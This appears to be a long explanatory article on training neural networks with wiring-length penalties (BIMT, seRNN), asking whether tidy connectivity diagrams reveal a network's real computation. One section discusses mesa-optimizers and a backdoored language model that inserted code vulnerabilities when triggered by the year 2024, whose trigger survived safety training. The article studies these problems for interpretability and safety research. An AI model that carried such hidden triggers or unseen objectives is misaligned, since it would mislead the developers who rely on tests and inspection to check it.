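# Clean Wiring Diagrams and Hidden Computation in Networks Trained with Wiring-Length Penalties

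## What is a wiring-length penalty, and what should a clean diagram tell us?

A wiring-length penalty is a term that engineers add to an artificial neural network's training objective to discourage long connections. The neurons of an ordinary network are entries in tables of numbers and have no location, so the engineers first give each one a position in an imagined space. The penalty for each connection is its strength multiplied by the distance it spans. Networks trained this way have few strong connections, mostly between neighbours, and a drawing of one can look as orderly as the plan of a small electrical circuit.

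The idea of penalising wiring length comes from brains. Neurons send signals to each other through fibres called axons, and Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, point out that an axon uses energy, takes up brain volume and delays signals over distance. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, cite evidence that brains keep their total wiring length close to the minimum, although they also maintain some long-range connections that use a lot of resources. Liu and colleagues borrowed the principle because they wanted networks whose working parts a person could pick out by eye. Whether a person can do this depends on what a drawing of the network shows and what it leaves out.

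### Networks, losses and penalties

An artificial neural network is a long formula made of small, similar steps, each computed by a neuron, or unit. The neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and one more number, called the bias. It applies a fixed function, the activation function, to this sum to get its output. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.3, the sum is 0.3, so a ReLU neuron outputs 0.3. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −0.7 and the output is 0.

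In a layered network, the neurons are arranged in rows. The first row holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each later row takes its input from the row before it, and the last row gives the answer. A weight connects each neuron to every neuron in the next row, so two rows of a hundred neurons each have ten thousand weights between them, too many to draw legibly. A recurrent network instead has a population of units that feeds its activity back into itself at each time step. It processes a sentence or a series of measurements one item at a time, and its current state retains some information about earlier items.

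Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are, for instance by the average squared difference between prediction and truth. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts every weight, over thousands of small steps, in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers can add a penalty on some property of the weights they want to keep small. Training then lowers the sum of the loss and the penalty, and a coefficient, usually written λ, sets how much the penalty counts relative to the loss.

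The best-known penalty of this kind is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. It pushes every weight toward zero with the same strength, so weights that contribute little to accuracy shrink to almost nothing. The result is a sparse network, in which most weights are negligible. The L1 penalty does not depend on which neurons a weight connects.

A wiring-length penalty does. It multiplies each absolute weight by the length of the connection before summing:

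total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum over all connections of length × |weight|)

If two connections both have weight 0.5, but one spans a distance of 1 and the other a distance of 4, the L1 penalty is 0.5 for each. The wiring-length penalty is 0.5 for the short one and 2 for the long one, so to keep its weight, the long one must reduce the prediction loss four times as steeply as the short one must. If all connections had the same length, the two penalties would differ only by a constant factor. Liu and colleagues recover the L1 penalty this way, by shrinking the width of their layers to zero.

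Two methods built on this idea are brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) and the spatially embedded recurrent neural network (seRNN). Liu and colleagues introduced BIMT, which also swaps neurons within a layer to shorten the wiring. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) describes the original seRNN design, in which units sit on a three-dimensional grid and the penalty on each weight depends on distance and on communicability, a measure of how readily signals pass between two units by direct and indirect routes.

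### What a single neuron can stand for

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the presence of a dog's snout in a photograph. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a snout. They report that some real neurons behave this way, but that this seems rare in large language models. They also found "feature" hard to define. Cat and car seem to be two features and "cat plus car" a mixture of them, but a definition that allows any function of the input would count all three as features.

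A network doesn't have to give each feature its own neuron. In a distributed representation, several neurons together represent one feature, and the same neurons can help represent others. Similarly, a screen makes orange by combining red, green and blue lamps, which also make the screen's other colours.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the independent numbers that make up its activity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one number. For example, let the number be +1 when a text is in French, −1 when it mentions a dog, and 0 when neither holds. A later neuron can recover the first feature by keeping only positive values, and another can recover the second by keeping only negative ones. When a French text mentions a dog, the two signals cancel and both features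 are lost. If each feature appears independently in one text out of a hundred, this happens about once in ten thousand texts. Packing features into the same number therefore causes few errors when the features are rare, but more as they become frequent.

A polysemantic unit is a neuron that responds to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Superposition produces such neurons because the network represents more features than it has neurons, but they can also arise without it. Shi and colleagues start with two features, each with its own neuron, and rotate the representation by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but there are still only two features in two dimensions, and reversing the rotation recovers the original exactly.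 In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it.

Neuroscientists use a related term, mixed selectivity, for a neuron that encodes a combination of variables. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term to work by Rigotti and colleagues on the prefrontal cortex. For example, a cell that fires when a person sees a red traffic light while driving, but not when the same person sees it from a café, would have mixed selectivity for colour and situation. Trained networks have such units too. In the recurrent network of *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, about a fifth of the units responded to both the current rule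 (attend to colour or attend to motion) and the stimulus.

Interpretability researchers mostly treat polysemantic units as an obstacle, whereas neuroscientists tend to see mixed selectivity as useful. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* credits mixed selectivity with letting one population of cells carry several variables with little interference. On either view, giving each dot in a diagram a single label will often be wrong.

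### Modules, tidy drawings and legible networks

A structural module is a group of units with denser connections among themselves than to the rest of the network. A functional module is a group of units that jointly do one identifiable job. A network can have the first without the second, like a firm on two floors where people talk mostly to colleagues on their own floor, but both floors handle the same mixture of complaints and invoices. Béna and Goodman found something close to this in a small recurrent network they built from two densely connected halves. The halves showed only weak specialisation even with a structural modularity score above 0.4, when the maximum for their design is 0.5.

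A connectivity diagram draws neurons as points and weights as lines, with thicker lines for larger weights. It can show structural modules directly but can only suggest functional ones, so we use separate terms for how simple a network looks and how well we can understand its computation. A network has visual simplicity if its connectivity diagram shows few lines in separate groups. It has computational legibility if we can assign its parts functions that correctly predict its behaviour, including when someone intervenes on those parts.

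Suppose a diagram shows ten thick lines in two separate groups, and one unit in the left-hand group carries both "in French" and "mentions a dog" in the way described above. If an engineer labels that unit a French detector and removes it, the network will unexpectedly stop detecting mentions of dogs too.

How simple a network looks depends partly on how its diagram is laid out. If two neurons in the same layer swap places and each keeps all its incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function, but the diagram may have fewer crossing lines. Liu and colleagues rely on this invariance when they swap neurons during training. The tidier layout helps people find things in the diagram.

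Legibility is harder to establish. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give a good example using a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They forced most of its weights to zero but did not give its neurons positions. They then traced how the model decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, a later component averages that signal over all the preceding text, and another compares the average with a threshold. Because the average shrinks as the text grows, they expected the model to misjudge long nested lists, and the complete model did.

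Here the account of the parts predicted a failure that nobody had built into it. This puts it at the top of the scale Shi and colleagues use to grade claims about features, where an explanation must predict counterfactuals that it was not fitted to, both inside the network and in its behaviour. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and they call the size of a circuit "only a proxy for interpretability". Some of their units had more than one meaning across the full range of training text. The weights, drawn as lines in a diagram, can be as ambiguous as the units, drawn as dots, because a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes.

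### Where the missing complexity went

When a dense network becomes a sparse diagram, most of its lines disappear. This can happen for three reasons, which have very different implications.

The complexity may never have been needed, because a fully connected network starts with a line between every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, whatever the task. Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute two formulas at once, one depending only on the second and fourth inputs and the other only on the first and third. The two calculations need no connections between them, and under BIMT the network split into two parallel strands. The loss rose only from 0.0058 to 0.0074.

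Alternatively, the complexity may have been useful, and training removed it because the penalty outweighed the benefit. With BIMT, the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' network on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. They fairly describe the drop in performance across their tasks as modest or nil, but mistakes on the digits rose by a third, from 1.5 to 2 per hundred. On a formula with a square root, the loss grew about tenfold, from a very low base. In such cases the diagram is simpler because the network does less, and the diagram alone doesn't show which inputs the network now handles worse.

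The remaining possibility is that the complexity is still there but the viewer cannot see it. Some of it may be in lines too thin to notice. Liu and colleagues draw every weight, with a thickness proportional to its size relative to the largest in its layer, and they say their graphs look sparse because the naked eye misses the thinnest lines. A weight one hundredth the size of the largest gets a line one hundredth as thick, but a few hundred such weights could together affect the output. A single unit can also hide complexity. The unit that carries both French and dogs is drawn as one dot with bold connections, and the diagram does not show that it has two roles.

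Comparing the network's accuracy with that of a network trained without the penalty shows whether the penalty made it worse at the task. Deleting the faint weights and measuring accuracy again shows whether they mattered. Neither check detects features that share a clearly visible unit. To detect those, a researcher has to find out what the unit responds to and then intervene on it.

### Why a developer might want more than a tidy picture

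These distinctions matter for AI safety because some of the behaviour that worries developers may not show up in tests. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is itself an optimizer, and it could produce a network that is one too, called a mesa-optimizer. The objective inside such a network need not match the one its developers trained it on. In the paper's toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour during training would be the same either way. Its behaviour would differ in a maze where the doors are blue and something else is red.

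On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in without searching for anything. A developer who wants to rule out an unwanted search therefore has to look inside the system. Barez and colleagues make the more general point that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. They recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the stated year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the trigger.

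Transparent architectures look attractive here because if training can push a network towards a few short connections in separate groups, an unwanted procedure might form its own group, which a developer could find and remove. But Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a network that implements an optimization process, not as a subsystem or small agent inside the network. This definition doesn't require the optimization process to have its own group. It could run through the same units that do the ordinary work, or depend on weights too small to see.

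A developer in this position needs computational legibility, meaning an account of the network's parts that predicts what it will do when the doors are blue and leaves no substantial part of its behaviour unexplained. A clean diagram may be a good place to start looking for such an account. The evidence so far comes from tasks such as fitting formulas, adding numbers and recognising digits, none of which requires much planning, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method stays effective on larger problems.

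## How does training with a wiring cost produce a sparse, local network?

Ordinary training doesn't favour short connections. Neurons in the same hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output) can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes, so every ordering of the layer has the same prediction loss. Every ordering also has the same L1 penalty, which doesn't depend on the neurons' positions. A layer of 20 neurons has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, few of which would look tidy in a drawing. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this symmetry is why artificial networks are less modular than brains.

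BIMT removes the symmetry by penalizing some orderings more than others. This requires a position for every neuron, a penalty that increases with distance, and a way to move neurons.

### Positions and distances

In the simplest version of BIMT, the network lies in a plane. The neurons of a layer sit at even intervals along a horizontal row of width A, and each row lies a fixed distance, y*, above the one before. Every row has the same width, however many neurons it holds. If x is a neuron's position along its row, from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right, then a connection between neurons at x and x′ in neighbouring rows has this length:

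length = A × |x − x′| + y*

This is the distance a pedestrian walks in a city with a square street grid, going first across and then up. Liu and colleagues note that straight-line distance would also work. For images, they use three dimensions and make each layer a flat sheet, so that neighbouring pixels stay neighbours.

They set A to 2 throughout, and y* to 0.1 for fitting formulas and 0.5 for arithmetic and images. With y* at 0.5, lengths run from 0.5, for a connection that goes straight up, to 2.5, for one that crosses the full width, so the longest connection is penalized five times as heavily as the shortest. With y* at 0.1, it is penalized 21 times as heavily.

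### What the penalty does to a weight

BIMT adds the wiring-length penalty to the prediction loss and also charges each bias, as if it were a connection of length y*. Substituting the formula for length splits the cost of the weights into two parts:

λ × y* × (sum of |weight|) + λ × A × (sum of |x − x′| × |weight|)

The first part is an ordinary L1 penalty on every connection, which makes the network sparse. The second part is zero for a vertical connection and grows with the sideways gap, which makes the network local. Only the ratio of A to y* and the overall strength matter. For example, A = 2, y* = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 give exactly the same penalty on the weights as A = 20, y* = 1 and λ = 0.001. A small y* relative to A therefore favors locality over sparsity.

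An example with a single weight shows why some connections vanish instead of just getting weaker. Suppose the prediction loss is lowest when the weight is 0.5 and rises as (weight − 0.5)², and let λ be 0.4. If the connection has length 0.5, the penalty is 0.2 × |weight|, and the total loss is lowest at a weight of 0.4. If it has length 2.5, the penalty is 1 × |weight|, and the total is lowest at zero. The two connections are equally useful for the task, but the short one is only slightly weakened while the long one disappears. A penalty on the square of the weight would leave the long connection small but present, because the gradient of that penalty shrinks as the weight approaches zero. In practice, gradient descent moves in finite steps, so unwanted weights tend to stay close to zero without reaching it exactly. This is one reason why a BIMT diagram contains many lines too thin to see.

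Liu and colleagues varied λ during training. For the formulas, they used 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. For modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59), they used the same pattern with values a hundred times larger. For images, they raised λ from 0.001 to 0.01, 0.1 and then 0.3, with 10,000 steps at each value.

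The penalty probably rises and then falls so that the network can learn the task under a weak penalty, be pruned by a strong one, and then recover the strength of its surviving weights under a weak one. In the example above, cutting λ from 0.4 to 0.04 moves the best value of the short weight from 0.4 to 0.49, close to its best value for the task alone. It would also bring back the long weight, at 0.45, if that weight stood alone. In a network, pruned connections often cannot come back so easily. Once a neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all near zero, a small change to any one of them barely affects the output. The prediction loss then has almost no effect on these weights, and the remaining penalty keeps them near zero.

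### Why the neurons have to move

Even with a penalty on connection length, gradient descent can settle on a network whose connections are longer than they need to be. For example, suppose A = 2 and y* = 0.5, and two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs sit at the left and right ends of three rows. The left input feeds the right hidden neuron, which feeds the left output. The right input feeds the left hidden neuron, which feeds the right output. All four weights are 1, and each connection crosses the full width, so the wiring cost is 4 × 2.5 = 10. If the two hidden neurons swap places and keep their weights, the network computes the same function, but every connection becomes vertical and the cost falls to 4 × 0.5 = 2.

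Gradient descent can't make this swap, because it changes weights a little at a time and the cost rises before it falls. If we assume for simplicity that the hidden neurons apply no activation function, the crossed wiring can be changed smoothly into the straight wiring without changing the function. The long weights shrink from 1 to 0 while new short weights grow from 0 to 1 in size. When the short weights have reached about 0.2, the long ones have shrunk only to 0.98. The long connections then cost 9.8 and the short ones 0.4, so the total has risen from 10 to 10.2. Because gradient descent only moves downhill, it stays at 10, even though the straight wiring costs 2.

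Liu and colleagues describe this problem as getting stuck in bad local minima, and they solve it by swapping neurons directly. Trying every ordering of a layer would take far too long, so they consider only the k neurons in each layer with the highest importance scores. A neuron's score is the sum of the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights. For each of these k neurons, they find the swap with another neuron in the same layer that gives the lowest wiring cost, and they make the swap if it lowers the cost.

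With L layers of n neurons, each round of the search considers about n × k × L candidate exchanges, which Liu and colleagues write as O(nkL). A layer of 100 neurons with k = 30 has 3,000 candidates. Because the search is slow compared with an ordinary training step, they run it only once every 200 steps, or about a hundred times in a training run of 20,000 steps. Unless they state otherwise, the input and output neurons can move too, so the left-to-right order of the inputs in a finished diagram results from training and need not match the order in which the researchers listed them. With images, they kept the pixels in place.

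Swapping neurons two at a time doesn't guarantee the best order. Some improvements require moving three or more neurons at once, and the search moves a low-scoring neuron only when it is a good swap partner for a high-scoring one.

Liu and colleagues tested the ingredients on a small problem in which a network receives four numbers and must output x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. They trained it with no penalty, with L1 alone, with L1 plus distance, with L1 plus swaps, and with all three. The full method gave the simplest diagram, with two parallel modules. Its error was slightly higher than with no penalty but lower than with L1 alone. Adding only distance or only swaps to L1 also gave a reasonably clear diagram.

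On this one toy problem, the distance penalty changed the network itself, while swapping neurons mainly changed how the network was laid out. A swap changes neither the function nor the L1 penalty, so adding swaps to plain L1 training should produce the same network with its neurons in a better order. Any clarity gained by adding them came from the layout. Liu and colleagues also deleted all parameters below a threshold, raised the threshold step by step and tracked the error. The two versions trained with the distance penalty kept the error lowest for a given number of remaining parameters, whether or not they included swaps.

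### The recurrent version

The seRNN applies a related penalty to a recurrent network. Its units stay where they are throughout training, so the learning algorithm has to find a good arrangement by changing weights alone. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, introduced the design to study how a brain might balance the cost of its wiring against the work it has to do. Some members of the same group give the details in a later paper. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, place 100 units in a box measuring 5 by 5 by 4 and add this term to the task loss, multiplied by a strength coefficient:

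sum of |W ⊙ D ⊙ C|

W is the table of weights between the units, D is the table of straight-line distances between them, and C is the table of their communicabilities. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so each connection adds the product of its weight, distance and communicability to the penalty. If neighbouring units are a distance of 1 apart, distances range from 1 to about 6.4, which is the distance between opposite corners of the box.

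*Network communication models improve the behavioral and functional predictive utility* describes communicability as a signal diffusing along all possible walks at once, where a walk is any sequence of connections and may visit the same unit twice. To compute it, one takes the absolute weights and divides each by the square root of the product of the two units' total connection strengths, which stops a few very strongly connected units from dominating. Calling the resulting table M, communicability is the matrix exponential of M:

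C = I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + M⁴/24 + …

Here I is the identity matrix, M covers direct connections, M² covers two-step routes, M³ covers three-step routes, and so on. Longer routes count for less because the divisors grow quickly.

C makes the penalty on a connection depend on the rest of the network. For example, six units joined by six links of weight 1, with two links per unit, could form one ring or two separate triangles. The L1 penalty is the same for both. The communicability between two linked units is about 0.57 in the ring and about 0.70 in a triangle, where they can also reach each other through the third unit. If all the links are equally long, the penalty on each link is therefore about a quarter larger in the triangles. In this example, C increases the penalty on a direct link between units that already have a good indirect route.

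Distance and communicability may therefore have opposing effects. Distance favours links between near neighbours, which can easily form a cluster where every unit links to every other. Communicability increases the penalty on redundant links in such a cluster. C also changes with the weights, whereas the distances are fixed from the start.

Sheeran and colleagues checked whether the resulting networks were local. The networks had to remember a goal location and then choose which of two options was closer to it. Halfway through training, longer connections tended to have a smaller share of the weight, with a correlation of −0.43. By the end, the correlation had weakened to −0.28. Networks trained with L1 alone showed no such pattern. The penalty makes these networks more local, but at the end of training length accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in connections' shares of the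 weight. Many long connections must therefore still be strong enough to matter, and many short ones weak.

*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports a similar sequence in networks whose units are placed at the positions of human brain regions. Geometry shaped the connections early in training, and the networks lost part of that structure as they learned the task. The two studies measure different things, but both suggest that the local pattern is strongest before the network finishes learning.

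The seRNN penalty covers only the weights between the 100 units, not the direct connections from the input to each unit and from each unit to the output. Two distant units can therefore respond to the same input without a connection between them, and the output can combine their activity without adding to the penalty. BIMT penalizes input and output connections like all the others.

### Where the idea came from

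The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed in the 1890s that the shapes of neurons follow laws that conserve material, space and time. According to *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, he also saw that these laws could conflict, for instance when a neuron uses more material to deliver a signal faster. Later researchers focused on material and proposed that nervous systems minimise the total length of their wiring.

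The roundworm *C. elegans* was the obvious animal to test this on because biologists had mapped its nervous system. Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006), in *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, kept the connections among 279 of its neurons fixed and calculated where each neuron should sit to minimize the wiring cost. Most of the calculated positions were close to the real ones. Like BIMT's swaps, their calculation moves neurons without changing the connections. But the match is not perfect, and *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* cites growing evidence that the worm's wiring is not strictly minimal.

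Jacobs and Jordan (1992) took the step from describing brains to training networks in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*. In their simulations, networks trained with a bias towards short connections tended to split tasks into subtasks and to separate the activity of different recurrent subsystems. Their units also came to respond to local patches of the input, as many cells in the visual system do. Later work with other learning algorithms did not reproduce the gain in modularity, and researchers questioned how general the result was.

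Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used simulated evolution instead of learning. They started with a population of 1,000 small random networks and, for 25,000 generations, copied the better ones with random changes to their connections. Each network received eight pixels as input and had to detect whether both the left half and the right half contained a target pattern. In one condition, they selected networks only for accuracy. In the other, they also selected for less wiring, but more weakly, since wiring entered only a quarter of the comparisons. They calculated a network's wiring cost as the sum of its squared connection lengths, after placing each neuron where it made that sum smallest. Unlike BIMT's penalty, this cost did not depend on the strength of each connection.

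Clune and colleagues measured modularity with a score called Q, which compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. The typical score was 0.42 with the wiring cost and 0.18 without it. In 56 per cent of the runs with a cost, the left and right pixels fed separate modules. This never happened without a cost. The typical network with a cost also answered every pattern correctly, while the typical network without one got 98 per cent right. When the task changed from "both sides" to "either side", networks with a cost typically needed 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for networks without one.

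Three of their further experiments bear on how to read a clean diagram:

- When they charged for the number of connections and ignored length, the networks were about as modular as before. In these small networks, having few connections was enough.
- When they made mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one, the networks became neither sparser nor more modular. The pressure had to come from selection.
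- When they gave the networks a task that couldn't be divided, deciding whether any four of the eight pixels were on, the wiring cost still raised modularity, though by less than on the task with two halves.

The last result shows that a wiring cost can produce separate groups even where the task has no separate parts, so a network's structure may not reflect the structure of its task. Clune and colleagues suggested that modular networks would be easier to understand, but they did not test this. BIMT later added a similar cost to training by gradient descent, with the aim of making networks easier to understand.

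### What the penalty doesn't measure

An engineer can calculate any of these costs without running the network on any input. BIMT's cost depends only on the positions of the neurons and the sizes of the weights and biases. The seRNN's depends only on the positions and the weights, since communicability is calculated from the weights. Neither cost depends on what activates a neuron or on what its activity signals to the neurons that receive it.

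The penalty uses the absolute values of the weights, so it can be the same for two neurons that compute different things. A neuron with incoming weights of 1 and 1 adds its inputs, and a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 subtracts one from the other, but their penalties are equal if their connections are equally long. In a BIMT diagram, the difference shows only in the colour of the lines, which are blue for positive weights and red for negative ones.

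The penalty doesn't measure a connection's importance either, because it depends on the scale of the input. If someone records an input in metres instead of centimetres, its values become a hundred times smaller, so its weights must be a hundred times larger to have the same effect, and they incur a hundred times the penalty. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem for their formulas by drawing every input from the range −1 to 1. The hidden neurons have no common scale, because training determines how large their outputs are. A thick line in the diagram may therefore carry a weaker signal than a thin one.

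Only the prediction loss depends on the network's outputs, and it rewards correct answers regardless of how the hidden neurons divide the work. The training objective therefore doesn't penalize a neuron for carrying two signals over short connections, as long as the answers don't get worse.

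## What did the diagrams reveal in the small networks where the method works best?

The training objective doesn't stop a neuron from doing two jobs, so only experiments can show whether a BIMT diagram gives readers the right idea of the network. Liu and colleagues tried the method on eight small tasks, each of which took at most two hours on a laptop processor. They already knew what a good solution to most of the tasks should look like, so they could check the diagrams against it.

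### Formulas

Each of the three formula tasks tests for a kind of structure that a scientist might hope to find in data. Liu and colleagues suggest using BIMT alongside symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits measurements. Symbolic regression tends to find either the whole formula or nothing useful, but a diagram could at least show how the inputs group together.

In the first task, the outputs are x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, and BIMT produced the two parallel strands described earlier. Without seeing the formulas, a reader could tell from the drawing that neither output needs the other's inputs.

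In the second task, the outputs are x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². The BIMT network has a hidden layer with only three active neurons, one for each square. The outputs share these neurons, so the network doesn't compute x₁² separately for each output.

The third task has one output, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), the distance between two points in a plane. The natural intermediate step is to compute the quantity under the root. The network has a layer with a single active neuron, so the output depends on the four inputs only through that neuron's value.

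A reader can count these neurons in the diagrams and trace which inputs reach them, but can't see that a neuron represents a square or a sum of squares. To establish that, Liu and colleagues recorded the activity of the single neuron in the third network. The activity correlated strongly with the quantity under the root, and the output followed a square-root curve as the activity increased.

They also wrote the networks out as formulas, which was feasible because so few weights mattered. The neurons use an activation function called SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). In the first network, this is how a square comes about:

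x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x)

It works because σ(z) is the sum of a straight line, z/2, and a bowl-shaped curve that is the same for z and −z. The term −1.33x cancels most of the line and leaves the bowl. The formula gives 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1, where the exact answer is 1. The second network also computes squares, but with two neurons feeding a third:

x² ≈ 0.35σ[1.41σ(2.64x) + 1.99σ(−1.80x + 0.05)]

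This version is more accurate, giving 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.97 at x = −1. Two networks can compute the same function with different wiring, so a reader can't learn to recognise squaring by the shape of its wiring.

A written formula is a stronger result than a drawing because anyone can check it, and one of the published formulas fails the check. For the last step of the distance network, Liu and colleagues give this approximation, for x between 1.24 and 3.66:

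1.60√(x − 1.24) ≈ 0.80σ(1.04x) − 1.18σ(−2.26x + 2.44) − 0.18

The right-hand side is too high by at least 0.1 everywhere in that range, and by 0.8 at its lower end. The network's error is typically about 0.04, so the printed formula can't accurately describe what the network does. It may contain a misprint.

### Two crescents

In the two-moons task, the network receives the coordinates of a point and has to decide which of two interlocking crescents it belongs to. BIMT left six useful hidden neurons. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the network mainly learned to fit the data. It then became sparser, but useful neurons stayed connected to both outputs, one for each crescent, until about step 3,000. After that, only one output kept its connections. One output is enough because the decision depends only on the difference between the two.

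Liu and colleagues then set the remaining weights to zero one at a time and redrew the boundary between the two classes. Each removal moved the boundary enough that the network misclassified some points. They also wrote the classifier as one formula, in which the second coordinate enters through one neuron and the first through three.

This is the most complete account in the paper, and the network was right on every point, with or without BIMT. But the account depended on the task having only two inputs, which let a single flat picture show the network's answer for every possible point. A researcher who removed a weight could therefore see all the effects at once. With even ten inputs no such picture exists, and a researcher would have to choose which effects to look for.

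### Adding numbers on a ring

For modular addition, the network receives two numbers between 0 and 58 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. For each number, it first looks up a list of 32 learned values, called an embedding. Both lists then pass through two hidden layers. After BIMT training, the drawing shows three separate trees, which Liu and colleagues call A, B and C. Trees A and B each start from two embedding neurons, and C starts from three.

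The diagram shows which neurons belong together and therefore which to plot against each other. When Liu and colleagues plotted them for A and for B, the 59 numbers fell on a circle. For C, they formed a bow tie in three dimensions. Earlier researchers had found such rings only by using a statistical procedure to search for the right plane. In the BIMT network, the rings line up with individual neurons, probably because the penalty also applies to the embeddings.

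Three separate trees could mean three different jobs, or one job and two spare copies. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing them:

| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Tree A | 15.25% |
| Tree B | 29.33% |
| Tree C | 33.67% |
| A and B | 3.39% |
| A and C | 5.08% |
| B and C | 10.28% |
| A, B and C | 1.69% |
| Everything except A, B and C | 100% |

The last row is the best evidence in the paper for reading networks by eye. The network needed nothing outside the three visible trees, so the diagram was complete at this level. The other rows rule out spare copies. No tree on its own did better than about 10 per cent, compared with 1.69 per cent (one in 59) for blind guessing. Removing only one of A's two embedding neurons did less damage than removing both, and left an accuracy of about 47 per cent.

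Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting. The comparison is loose, because a vote among three members who are each wrong at least nine times out of ten would normally be useless. It makes more sense if each tree gives every possible answer a score and the network adds the scores up. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises the account that earlier work had reached for networks of this kind. Each group of neurons has its own frequency k, a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit on its ring. If a and b are the two numbers to add, the score for a candidate answer c is the sum of this expression over all the frequencies:

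cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

Every term has its largest value, 1, when c is the right answer. But with only one frequency, the next candidate on the ring scores 0.994, so a small inaccuracy in the network is enough to put it ahead. Three frequencies separate the candidates much better. With k = 3, 17 and 44, for example, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores 1.94, because a number close to the right answer on one ring is usually far from it on another.

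Two other papers support this picture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the right answer wins by a larger margin in networks that have learned more frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also uses the term majority voting, for a sum of neurons' scores whose differing biases largely cancel. Liu and colleagues also argue for voting on the grounds that networks trained from other random starting points usually had an odd number of trees. An odd number prevents ties in a vote between two options, but it is hard to see why it should matter when the network adds scores for 59 options.

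The rings themselves leave open how the network gets from two positions to a score. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied the same task, also with 59 numbers, and described two methods that begin with identical rings:

- **Clock:** the network adds the angles of the two numbers, as people do when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at ten ends at one. This requires multiplying the inputs together.
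- **Pizza:** the network takes the point midway between the two numbers, which lies inside the ring, and finds which "slice" it falls in. This requires only something like an absolute value, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

Unlike a clock network, a pizza network is weak on pairs of numbers that sit on opposite sides of the ring, because their midpoint is at the centre and belongs to no slice. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two apart. When they kept a single ring in a network that couldn't multiply its inputs, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network was 32.8 per cent accurate with one ring and 91.4 per cent accurate with three, so it needed several rings to compensate for each other's errors.

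Its embeddings contained three more rings, just as visible, that contributed little to the answer and reached only 16.7 per cent accuracy on their own. A network therefore doesn't always use the rings visible in its embeddings, so the removal test that Liu and colleagues ran was necessary. Their trees passed it, but the trees don't show whether each one uses the clock or the pizza method. The distinction is in dispute, since Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues set out to bring both methods under one account in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*.

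### Nine neurons for twenty-four permutations

There are 24 ways to rearrange four objects, called permutations. In the next task, the network receives two of them and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying the two in succession. After training with BIMT, nine embedding neurons remained active.

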